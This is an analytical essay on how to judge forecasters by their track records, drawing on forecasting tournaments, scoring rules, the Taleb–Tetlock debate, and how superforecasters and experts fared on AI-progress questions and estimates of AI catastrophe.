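*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* tracked how the value of a track record grows as questions resolve. Its data come from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched as a successor to ACE. In the 2018 season, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions, and in the 2019 season, 547 paid Mechanical Turk workers forecast 398. Participants also took tests of numerical reasoning and political knowledge, and filled in an AOT questionnaire.

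Numerical reasoning predicted accuracy in both seasons, with correlations of .15 to .30. AOT's correlation with accuracy was .15 to .20 among the volunteers, higher than in the Good Judgment Project, but .04 or less among the paid workers. The paid workers' answers to the AOT items were barely consistent with one another (a reliability of .24), which would have made any real relationship look weaker. Education helped to predict accuracy only among the volunteers. Together, traits and demographics explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second.

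The researchers estimated skill from past forecasts in three ways. The simplest averaged people's scores after standardising them within each question. Another also adjusted for how long before the outcome each forecast came. The most elaborate used item response theory, a method for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty:

accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + luck

Here t is the time left until the question resolves. A typical forecaster's accuracy is b₀ far in advance and b₁ at the end, and b₂ is how quickly the question gets easier. The forecaster's skill is θ, and λ is how strongly the question separates good forecasters from bad ones. If λ is close to zero, skill makes little difference on that question, so forecasts on it provide almost no information about who is skilled.

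As more questions resolved, the researchers re-estimated each forecaster's skill and used it to predict accuracy on later questions. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than traits did in both seasons. Forecasters didn't have to answer all 20, and the paid workers had made an average of only nine forecasts each by then, including revisions.

But "past performance" included how active people had been. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person made predicted later accuracy better than estimated skill did until more than 40 questions had resolved, so an early record mostly identified diligent people. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session, which evened out their activity, and estimated skill was the better predictor from the start.

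### Whether traits add anything to a record

The same data show how little traits contribute once a record exists. In a final test, the researchers built records from the first 60 questions of one season and the first 150 of the other, and predicted accuracy on the last questions of each:

| Information used | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | .22 | .21 |
| Simple record | .28 | .48 |
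| Simple record and traits | .30 | .48 |
| Record adjusted for timing | .36 | .55 |
| Record adjusted for timing, and traits | .35 | .54 |
| Item response record | .41 | .55 |
| Item response record and traits | .39 | .54 |

Adding traits never raised the correlation by more than .02 and slightly lowered it for the better records. Adjusting for timing made a much bigger difference.

Traits did better at weighting a crowd. In the first season, the average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271 on the 0-to-2 scale. Giving more weight to people with favourable traits improved that to 0.239, and the best combination of records and traits was only slightly better, at 0.236. Traits helped less in the second season. Weighting a crowd only requires sorting people roughly because their errors partly cancel out, which doesn't happen when a novice has to choose between two experts.

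When Atanasov and Himmelstein added people's accuracy on other questions to their regression, the model gave no weight to intelligence, AOT or political knowledge. It still gave weight to how people forecast on the test questions, mainly how close they were to the crowd, but also whether they made bolder first forecasts and smaller updates. So a person's current forecast is worth examining even when they have a long record, but a questionnaire about thinking style adds nothing measurable.

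### How long a record must be

The Good Judgment Project's accuracy scores had a reliability of .88, based on about 121 questions per person. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of how reliable a shorter record would be. If one question has a reliability of ρ, a record of n questions has a reliability of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Setting this equal to .88 when n is 121 gives ρ ≈ .057. The square root of a record's reliability is its correlation with true skill, which can be converted into the chance that the forecaster with the better record really is the better of two:

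| Questions in the record | Reliability | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .06 | 58% |
| 5 | .23 | 66% |
| 10 | .38 | 71% |
| 25 | .60 | 78% |
| 50 | .75 | 83% |
| 100 | .86 | 88% |

Reliability also determines how far to discount an impressive score. If someone has beaten the average by 0.30 over ten questions, and reliability at that length is .38, the best estimate of her real advantage is .38 × 0.30, or about 0.11, and the rest was probably luck.

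Actual records roughly fit the formula. The paid workers answered about 55 questions each, or about 27 per half-season, and the formula gives a reliability of .62 for that number. Their accuracy in the two halves of the season correlated at .54 to .66, depending on the scoring method. Atanasov and Himmelstein's forecasters were more consistent than the formula predicts, with a correlation of .74 between halves of about 21 questions each, compared with a predicted .57.

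By this calculation, even a short record is more informative than most markers. One scored question would predict later accuracy about as well as the project's intelligence tests did (.22), and about six would predict it as well as update size did (.45). But a tournament question is far more informative than an ordinary prediction, because it is scored daily and has hundreds of competitors.

### Why public figures' records are worth less

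Public figures rarely make predictions that anyone can score this way. Suppose a commentator calls ten events "likely" and six of them happen. If "likely" meant 60%, his average Brier score is 0.48 on the 0-to-2 scale, slightly better than the 0.50 he would get by always saying 50%. If it meant 90%, his score is a much worse 0.66. Because he gave no number, his critics and admirers can each choose the reading they prefer.

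A commentator also chooses what to predict, and can build up an excellent record by giving a 1% chance to things that almost never happen. Audiences select too, because they notice people who have been strikingly right. If 1,000 commentators guessed the outcomes of ten coin tosses, about 11 would get at least nine right. A novice who hears about one of those 11 needs to know how many others were guessing, and whether anyone kept track of that commentator's misses.

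Comparing two experts is even harder because they seldom predict the same event at the same time. If one predicts an election a week ahead and another predicts an invention five years ahead, their raw scores can't be compared because nobody knows what an average forecaster would have scored on either.

Predictions on one subject also tend to come true or fail together. Someone might make ten predictions about which tests AI systems will pass and by when, and be right about all ten because progress was generally fast. If the luck in any two predictions correlates at c, then n of them are worth about as much as

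n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = .3, ten predictions count as 2.7 and a hundred count as 3.3. A long list of correct calls about AI may therefore be good evidence that someone was right about one underlying trend, but it is much weaker evidence of general forecasting skill.

Even a good record may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's long-run study of political experts, calibration on short-range questions correlated at .53 with calibration on long-range ones, and the figure for discrimination was .44. Between questions inside and outside the experts' specialty, the correlations were .39 for calibration and .31 for discrimination. So skill does transfer, but a novice who uses a record on elections to judge a forecast about AI decades ahead needs it to carry over to both a different subject and a longer time range. A record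 on AI questions would remove only the difference in subject.

### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

For questions that resolve late or never, researchers have looked for something to score against other than the outcome. One option is the combined forecast of a skilled crowd. If a forecaster says p and the crowd says c, her proxy score is

2(p − c)²

and lower is better. This works if the crowd's forecast is a good estimate of the true probability. When an event really has a chance c of happening, a forecaster who says p should expect a Brier score of 2(p − c)² + 2c(1 − c). The last term is the same for everyone, so the proxy score ranks forecasters exactly as their expected Brier scores would. If the crowd says 20%, someone who says 25% has a proxy score of 0.005 and someone who says 60% has 0.32.

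Proxy scores, which measure how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's, have predicted accuracy in tests. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, they correlated at .60 with accuracy on other questions, and scores based only on first forecasts correlated at .52. The review also describes an experiment by Himmelstein and colleagues in which 175 people forecast 11 events five times each. Their proxy scores on some events correlated at .44 with their Brier scores on the others. In an earlier test by Witkowski and colleagues, which compared forecasters in pairs, the one with the better proxy score over 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

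But all these tests used questions on which the crowd was usually close to right. If the true chance is 50% and the crowd says 20%, proxy scoring penalises a forecaster who correctly says 50% by 0.18 and gives a perfect score to one who repeats the crowd's 20%. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that scoring against a consensus may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views. In the experiment with 175 people, it was slightly better at detecting poor forecasters than strong ones. Surrogate scoring, a related method, is designed to estimate and correct the crowd's errors, and has done slightly better than proxy scoring across 14 datasets.

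On AI catastrophe, the result would depend on which crowd is used. The researcher at 2% looks better than his colleague at 40% if the crowd's forecast is 5%, but worse if it is 30%. The novice would first have to know which crowd to trust, which is close to the question she started with. She could still use a crowd indirectly, by comparing the two researchers' proxy scores on many less contentious questions.

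Another option is reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets.

People could in principle win such a game without thinking about the question. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all give the same figure from a quick search, or all do careful research and arrive at 500 million. All three outcomes are stable because nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, and expects careful research to lead to the same answer, the others do best by doing the research too.

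Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters scored on how well they predicted others' forecasts were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, but the forecasters converged on a ranking of the policies that the researchers consider sound in hindsight.

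The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try to be accurate. But it doesn't test whether the people who best predict others' forecasts are also the best forecasters, and a novice would need to know that to use these scores as a track record.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from reporting what they alone know. A forecaster who has read an important but obscure article has an incentive to ignore it if she expects the other team to have missed it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss the article. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it and shares what she finds, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

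That reply works for facts that people accept once they see them, but people who have read the same arguments about AI catastrophe still reach very different estimates. The method assumes that careful researchers expect one another to reach the same answer. A forecaster who believes the risk is 40% but expects the other team's median to be 5% will earn more by saying 5%, even if her own estimate is right.

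In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging which questions and explanations are most useful. They accept that it may improve forecasts only modestly, and perhaps only one to five years ahead, but argue that even this could be very valuable because so many lives are at stake.

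## Bold conviction and correct calls on rare, transformative change

Forecasting tournaments reward people who are accurate on average, mostly about situations where little changes. Defenders of hedgehogs argue that these averages can hide the people who foresee a rare upheaval. Tetlock himself gave an example on the podcast Freakonomics. Anyone who predicted that Hosni Mubarak would remain president of Egypt was right year after year, until protests forced him out in 2011. That forecaster would have had an excellent record but missed the change that mattered most. A hedgehog with a theory of why such regimes collapse might have foreseen it, despite a much worse record.

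Gardner and Tetlock take this defence seriously. On Cato Unbound, they granted that when something really surprising happens, some hedgehog can usually claim to have predicted it. They called these successes "grand slam homeruns", which come with a high rate of false alarms. They wrote that whether the hits are worth the false alarms is a value judgment.

The Good Judgment Project's data can't settle the matter because the project tested very few forecasts of events that informed people would have put at 1%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournament used questions whose outcomes specialists thought 10% to 90% likely, because nobody can show much skill on questions that are nearly certain or nearly random.

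### A hundred possible upheavals

Suppose 100 upheavals, such as revolutions, crashes and wars, are possible over some period, and 5 of them happen. A cautious forecaster knows how common such events are but can't tell which are coming, so she gives each a 5% chance. A bold forecaster gives 20 of them a 90% chance and the other 80 a 1% chance. Four of his 20 happen, and so does one of the 80.

| Forecaster | The 20 he flagged | The other 80 | Brier score (0 to 1) | Logarithmic penalty |
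|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| Bold | 90% | 1% | 0.140 | 0.43 |
| Bold, recalibrated | 20% | 1.25% | 0.042 | 0.15 |

The bold forecaster's Brier score is three times as bad as the cautious forecaster's, almost entirely because of his 16 false alarms. He also does worse on the logarithmic score, which Tetlock recommends for cataclysms. But the upheavals he flagged were 16 times as likely to happen as the ones he dismissed. Replacing his 90% with 20% and his 1% with 1.25%, the rates at which those events happened, would make his forecasts better than the cautious ones on both scores, and no such correction could improve the cautious forecasts.

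His alarms can be useful even to someone who ignores the scores. Let a false alarm cost 1, meaning the price of preparing for something that doesn't happen, and let a miss cost M. Preparing for an event with probability p is worthwhile when

M > (1 − p)/p

At 20% that means M above 4, and at 1.25% it means M above 79. Between those values, the best policy is to prepare for the 20 upheavals he flagged and ignore the rest:

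| Cost of a miss | Never prepare | Always prepare | Prepare for his 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 95 | 18 |
| 19 | 95 | 95 | 35 |
| 100 | 500 | 95 | 116 |

The cautious forecaster gives everything the same probability, so people who rely on her have to prepare for everything or nothing.

This doesn't mean boldness is valuable in itself. If the bold forecaster had chosen his 20 at random, they would have included one upheaval on average, and following him would never have been better than both alternatives.

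The example is also generous to him. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers offer rough figures, based on the tournament, for how many false alarms forecasters must accept to catch a given share of real events. Applied to the 100 upheavals, they give:

| Share of the 5 upheavals caught | Superforecaster's false alarms | Ordinary forecaster's false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 29 |
| 84% | 48 | 64 |
| 99% | 86 | 91 |

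The bold forecaster caught 80% of the upheavals with only 16 false alarms. To do that, he would have to be far better at spotting upheavals than superforecasters are at answering ordinary questions, even though upheavals are probably harder to predict.

Correcting his numbers also requires a long record. Even if 4 of his 20 alarms were right, the true success rate of his alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. With someone who has raised only one alarm, a novice has almost no basis for a correction.

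### Taleb and Tetlock on the size of disasters

The example treats every upheaval as equally harmful. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks forecasting researchers go badly wrong by ignoring how big events are. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the harm depends on the size of the event. They warn that using yes-or-no bets as protection against such harm "can be disastrous". In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) complains that economists and decision researchers still use one as a proxy for the other.

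They later fell out over what this implies for tournaments. In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade", because they thought its promoters were passing off a sports-like contest as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that this had never been the goal. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula. If X is the harm and K is some threshold, the expected harm from events above the threshold is

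K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term multiplies the chance of passing the threshold by the harm at the threshold. The integral adds the harm beyond it, which can be much larger when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning extreme values are common enough to dominate the average.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance to a pandemic that kills more than a million people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 100,000 expected deaths. In a common model of fat tails, called a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and a lower α means a fatter tail. The formula then gives:

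| α | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 3 | 150,000 |
| 1.5 | 300,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 million |
| 0.5, with deaths capped at 8 billion | about 18 million |

Two people could therefore agree on the 10% and disagree more than a hundredfold about how much harm to expect. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for both pandemics and wars, a value at which the average would be infinite without a cap. They add that if disasters become rarer but much larger, the chance of passing a threshold can fall while the expected harm rises. A forecaster who correctly lowers her probability could then falsely reassure people.

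Averaging experts' estimates of how big a disaster will be may not help either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in expert estimates of quantities seem to have very fat tails themselves. In his simulations, averages of samples from such distributions could fail to settle on a value because new outliers kept shifting them.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers don't dispute the mathematics. They compare Taleb's complaint to dismissing scientists' 30% improvement to people's eyesight because nobody can yet see a predator miles away. In their view, forecasters should get better at telling real threats from false ones, and policymakers should decide how many false alarms to accept. They see Taleb's work as an argument for accepting more false alarms, which would make the two programmes complementary. Taleb and colleagues deny this, saying that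 skill at predicting whether an event will cross a threshold provides no information about how much harm follows if it does.

That denial seems too strong. The probability of crossing the threshold appears in the formula, so for a given tail, doubling that probability doubles the expected harm. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also point out that precaution requires probabilities. Some people have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If nobody may ask how likely such a story is, anyone with a frightening enough story can block a technology.

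Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic the next year from 1% to 10%. The examples suggest opposite conclusions about whether refining a probability matters, and the rule for when to prepare explains why. Going from 15% to 17% changes the decision only if a miss is between 4.9 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, while going from 1% to 10% changes it if a miss is anywhere from 9 to 99 times as bad.

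Taleb's objection has less force for human extinction, because the death toll can't get larger. The probability then matters more, but nobody has shown that forecasters can estimate it well. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they have sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events get rarer, and that nobody has tested superforecasting teams on such risks. The Brier score could hardly detect an improvement. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and a forecaster says 1 in 1,000, the tenfold error worsens her expected score by less than a millionth.

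### What one spectacular hit is worth

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that people can select for bad judgment when they look for a gifted forecaster of upheavals in the usual way, by finding someone who predicted the last one. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters.

Fang explained on Freakonomics that she and Denrell analysed seven consecutive twice-yearly surveys in which a newspaper asked about 50 leading economists to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct calls on unusual events, six, also had the worst overall record. His forecasts of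 interest rates and inflation missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Fang and Denrell think this happens because sensible forecasters rarely make extreme predictions. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises their argument that, because extreme outcomes are rare, someone who uses all the available information will seldom predict one, while someone who overreacts to a few signals will often do so.

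A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose inflation's deviation from its usual level follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two forecasters each see a signal equal to the true deviation plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1 point. Half the variance in the signal is noise, so the best forecast is half the signal. The rational forecaster makes that forecast, while the overreactor forecasts the whole signal.

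One year, inflation turns out to be 2.5 points above normal. The rational forecaster would have predicted a rise of more than 2 points only after a signal above 4, which had a 7% chance. The overreactor needed only a signal above 2, which had a 69% chance. If the two types are equally common, someone who predicted a rise that large is an overreactor about 91% of the time. Yet the overreactor's average squared error over all years is twice the rational forecaster's.

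Both forecasters in this example receive equally good information, and anyone who knew about the overreaction could correct it by halving the forecasts. So, as in the example of the 100 upheavals, a poor overall score doesn't prove that a bold forecaster's forecasts contain no useful information.

The survey evidence is also fairly thin. The seven surveys cover about three years, and the extreme outcomes were probably related, so an analyst who always expected high inflation could have been right several times because of one surge. The worst record is one person's. The laboratory results and the model make the general finding more believable than the survey evidence alone would.

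The share of a person's bold predictions that came true is a more useful measure of forecasting skill than the number that did. People who make more bold predictions will have more hits and more misses, so counting only hits mostly measures boldness. But if two people have each made 20 equally bold predictions and one has four hits while the other has one, the first is probably the better forecaster. Denrell's conclusion that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all therefore goes further than his evidence.

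Steven Levitt, an economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, illustrates this with his mother, who predicted a stock market crash every year. In 15 years she was right twice and talked a lot about it, and he had to remind her of the other 13. Her two correct predictions show no skill, because anyone who predicted a crash every year would have made them too. Levitt adds that people have every reason to keep mentioning a wild prediction that came true, but hardly anyone benefits from listing the ones that failed.

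In another case from the surveys, the economist Sung Won Sohn was one of the few who predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. A reader who knew only about the successful forecast and the jeans would have thought him a much better forecaster than those rankings suggest.

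The same caution applies to Taleb. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged him to be open about how his strategies for profiting from market crashes had performed. Taleb and colleagues answered that one track record can't support or refute a mathematical claim, and that a record can fail to show the risk of a rare loss. They are right about the mathematics, but someone who wants to know whether Taleb is good at judging which disasters to fear does need a record. Denrell finds him thoughtful but says it remains possible that "we all have been seduced by a few hits of his".

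### Credit for being early

If hedgehogs notice change before others do, a scoring rule that credits early forecasts might help them. Schuler and colleagues prefer a score that gives late errors more weight. It also credits early forecasts, by treating the days before someone's first forecast as if she had said 50%.

Take a yes-or-no question that stays open for ten days, about an event that then happens. If the weight rises steadily from 1 on the first day to 10 on the last, the scores on the 0-to-2 scale are:

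| Forecaster | Ordinary score | Time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Says 90% throughout | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Says nothing until the last day, then 90% | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Says 10% for five days, then 90% | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Says 90% for five days, then 10% | 0.82 | 1.18 |

The new score rewards people who are right early and stay right, but heavily penalizes those who are right early and then change their minds. Schuler and colleagues defend this by arguing that questions usually get easier with time, so someone who abandons a correct forecast was probably just lucky. They accept that people often have to act on early forecasts, but argue that lucky forecasts won't keep helping them.

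Applying this score to the Good Judgment Project increased the superforecaster teams' advantage, from a coefficient of .56 with the ordinary score to .85, and did not reveal an overlooked group of far-sighted forecasters. Some of the increase may only reflect diligence, since the new score penalises starting late. The questions weren't about rare upheavals, so the result is weak evidence about who would see one coming. But it does count against the idea that ordinary scoring makes superforecasters look good by ignoring who was early.

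### Two bold calls from 1968

On Cato Unbound, the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs with the example of Milton Friedman. In a 1968 address, Friedman said that continued inflation would not lower unemployment and would lead to stagflation, in which prices rise while the economy stagnates. This happened in the 1970s. Friedman had reasoned from one simple theory and ignored the large computer models of the time.

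Cochrane thinks Tetlock tested the wrong skill. He suggests that hedgehogs may be good at predicting what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy, even if they are bad at predicting what will happen next quarter. Gardner and Tetlock say this can be tested, but they doubt it. Policies are rarely adopted exactly as the forecaster imagined, which gives her an excuse when she is wrong. They also know of no evidence that experts predict policy changes better than other things.

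In the same year as Friedman's address, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) retells the story. Ehrlich, an accomplished specialist on butterflies, knew that animal populations can grow rapidly, outgrow their resources and crash. He reasoned that the human population was growing exponentially while the food supply was not, and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death within a decade. Instead, famine deaths fell from 50 per 100,000 people a year in the 1960s to 2.6 by the 1990s.

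A novice in 1968 would have had trouble telling these two forecasts apart by their style. Friedman and Ehrlich were both distinguished, and each applied one powerful idea and thought his critics were lost in details. Cochrane's example is persuasive because we already know that Friedman was right. To find out whether hedgehogs have an advantage on such questions, someone would have to list the bold theoretical predictions made around 1968, including Ehrlich's, before checking which came true.

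Ehrlich bet on resource prices against the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to overcome shortages. Ehrlich conceded the bet in 1990, but in a book that same year he wrote that "now the population bomb has detonated" and that only his timing had been a little off. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* recounts that he kept a large following and won prestigious awards.

Simon's win was weaker evidence than his admirers thought. Epstein reports that economists later checked metal prices for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 62% of the time. Someone who used that one bet to decide whom to trust would have relied heavily on which decade it happened to cover.

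In a more recent success, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita told an investment group in May 2010 that Mubarak's regime faced replacement within a year. Mubarak fell nine months later. Bueno de Mesquita based his forecast on game theory, which analyses how people act when each person's best choice depends on what the others do. He gathers facts from many experts and runs them through one model, so he describes his method as part fox and part hedgehog.

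His case is better than most because he has published many predictions in advance, and he says that others credit methods like his with about 90% accuracy. The economist Robin Hanson objected that he hadn't competed in an open contest against a wide range of foxes. Gardner and Tetlock wanted to know whether his model beats the average forecast of the experts who supply its facts. An average forecast often beats 80% or more of the individuals who contribute to it, so outperforming most experts wouldn't show that the model adds anything.

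### The correct contrarian

Some people claim to hold unpopular views for better reasons than other dissenters do. In a 2009 essay, *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky proposed a way to identify those who do. He began by observing that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably also more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He had no experiment to cite, but thought some people probably have a lasting tendency to hold contrarian views of all kinds.

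He then suggests that a smaller group may have a lasting tendency to be right when they disagree with the majority. One of his examples is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Someone who accepts it after following the physics may be good at judging other unpopular ideas, while someone who accepts it because it sounds exciting may be more likely to believe in homeopathy too.

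Physicists still disagree about many-worlds, so if Yudkowsky counts it as a correct contrarian view, he is grading people by whether they agree with him. A novice who did the same would end up trusting people who share her opinions. She needs unpopular claims that events have since settled, so that she can check them without understanding the original argument.

Hanson sets a similar standard in *Contrarian Excuses*. He argues that contrarian views are less accurate than standard ones on average, and that honest contrarians should accept that outsiders will start by doubting them. If they want outsiders to give them more credence, they should point to strong outward signs that correlate with contrarians being right. Saying that people laughed at Galileo isn't enough, because people also laughed at many cranks.

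Hanson thinks a person can meet this standard. In *How to Be a Usually Right Contrarian*, he says that one can be "often contrarian, and yet usually right" and names his own work on prediction markets among the results. In *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, he advises following specific expert data and theory even where most experts don't. He thinks mere rebelliousness leads to error more often than to wisdom. The advice is sensible, but Hanson's judgment of his own ideas isn't an independent test of it.

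Whether a view is contrarian depends on the comparison group, a question Muehlhauser raises first in *Is my view contrarian?*. A claim about AI may be unusual among economists but common among the people who build AI systems, so a forecaster who makes it can look bold or conventional depending on which group the novice compares them with.

The obvious test is whether the person's other bold calls came true. Suppose that one contrarian in ten is gifted, and that 40% of a gifted contrarian's bold calls come true, compared with 5% for the rest. A hit is then eight times as likely from a gifted contrarian, and a miss is about 0.63 times as likely. Bayes' rule gives these results:

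| Record of bold calls | Chance that the person is gifted |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1 hit | 47% |
| 2 hits | 88% |
| 1 hit and 5 misses | 8% |
| 2 hits and 13 misses | 2% |

Someone who hears only about two hits would be nearly convinced that the person is gifted. If she learned about 13 misses as well, as with Levitt's mother, she should think the person less likely to be gifted than a contrarian she knew nothing about. The percentages depend on the assumed rates, but she always has to count the misses.

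A fair test would also use what informed people expected at the time, because predicting something that everyone thought likely isn't bold. If a person has made 20 calls that the consensus put at 10% each, about two should come true by luck. Four or more would come true by luck 13% of the time, and six or more about 1% of the time. These figures assume that the calls are independent, which bold forecasts about AI progress may not be, and that the novice didn't pick the person because of the hits.

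## How forecasters have done on AI

AI has progressed faster since 2022 than most informed people expected, and some of them had recorded their forecasts as probabilities. Unlike those from the Good Judgment Project, these forecasts let researchers test whether people chosen for general forecasting skill also do well on a fast-changing subject, and whether the accurate ones are more or less worried about catastrophe.

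### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank staff who study threats to humanity in general.

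*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again and could revise their forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants also had incentives to share their best arguments, but that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months.

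The median estimates for AI, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report, were:

| Caused by AI before 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Experts gave every extinction risk a higher probability than superforecasters did, but the gap was much wider for AI than for nuclear or biological threats. A novice could reasonably side with the superforecasters, who had proven forecasting skill, or with the experts, who knew the subject. But the superforecasters had mostly proved that skill on short-term political questions, and people who study AI risk for a living may have chosen that work because they were already worried.

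### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of the tournament's 172, that had been resolved by 2025. Three of the questions were about how well language models would score on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

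| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less wrong. Their median date for Olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

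Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much these results favour the experts, who gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and multiplying the ratios as if they were independent, which gives about 65, would overstate the evidence. Counted as one observation, they give a ratio of about 2.8, which would raise a novice's confidence that the experts are the better guides to AI progress from 50% to 74%.

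Expecting fast progress made experts less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps AI experts understood AI better, or perhaps experts in general expect technology to move fast and AI happened to do so. There are too few outcomes to tell which explanation is right.

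Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual participants didn't beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had also lost to simple extrapolation. Assuming no change would have worked badly for forecasting AI, but it suited many of the other questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

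### Are the accurate forecasters more worried?

The institute also checked whether participants' near-term accuracy was related to their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants wasn't consistently more or less worried than the other quarters.

This is the most direct test so far of whether forecasting skill can settle the dispute over AI catastrophe, and it barely helps the novice. If she had relied only on the most accurate participants, she would still have had to choose between very different estimates.

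The test could have missed a weak relationship. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.15 to .15. If it were .15, the more accurate of two forecasters would also be the more worried one about 55% of the time. The accuracy scores rest on only 38 questions, so noise in them could hide a slightly stronger relationship. Nearly all the participants were also good forecasters compared with the general public, and this narrow range of skill could make a relationship harder to detect.

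The result also isn't fully independent of the earlier one. The two groups were equally accurate but disagreed strongly about AI risk, so accuracy across the whole sample could hardly have correlated strongly with worry. And the scores measure general skill, because they cover subjects such as bioweapons and carbon capture as well as AI.

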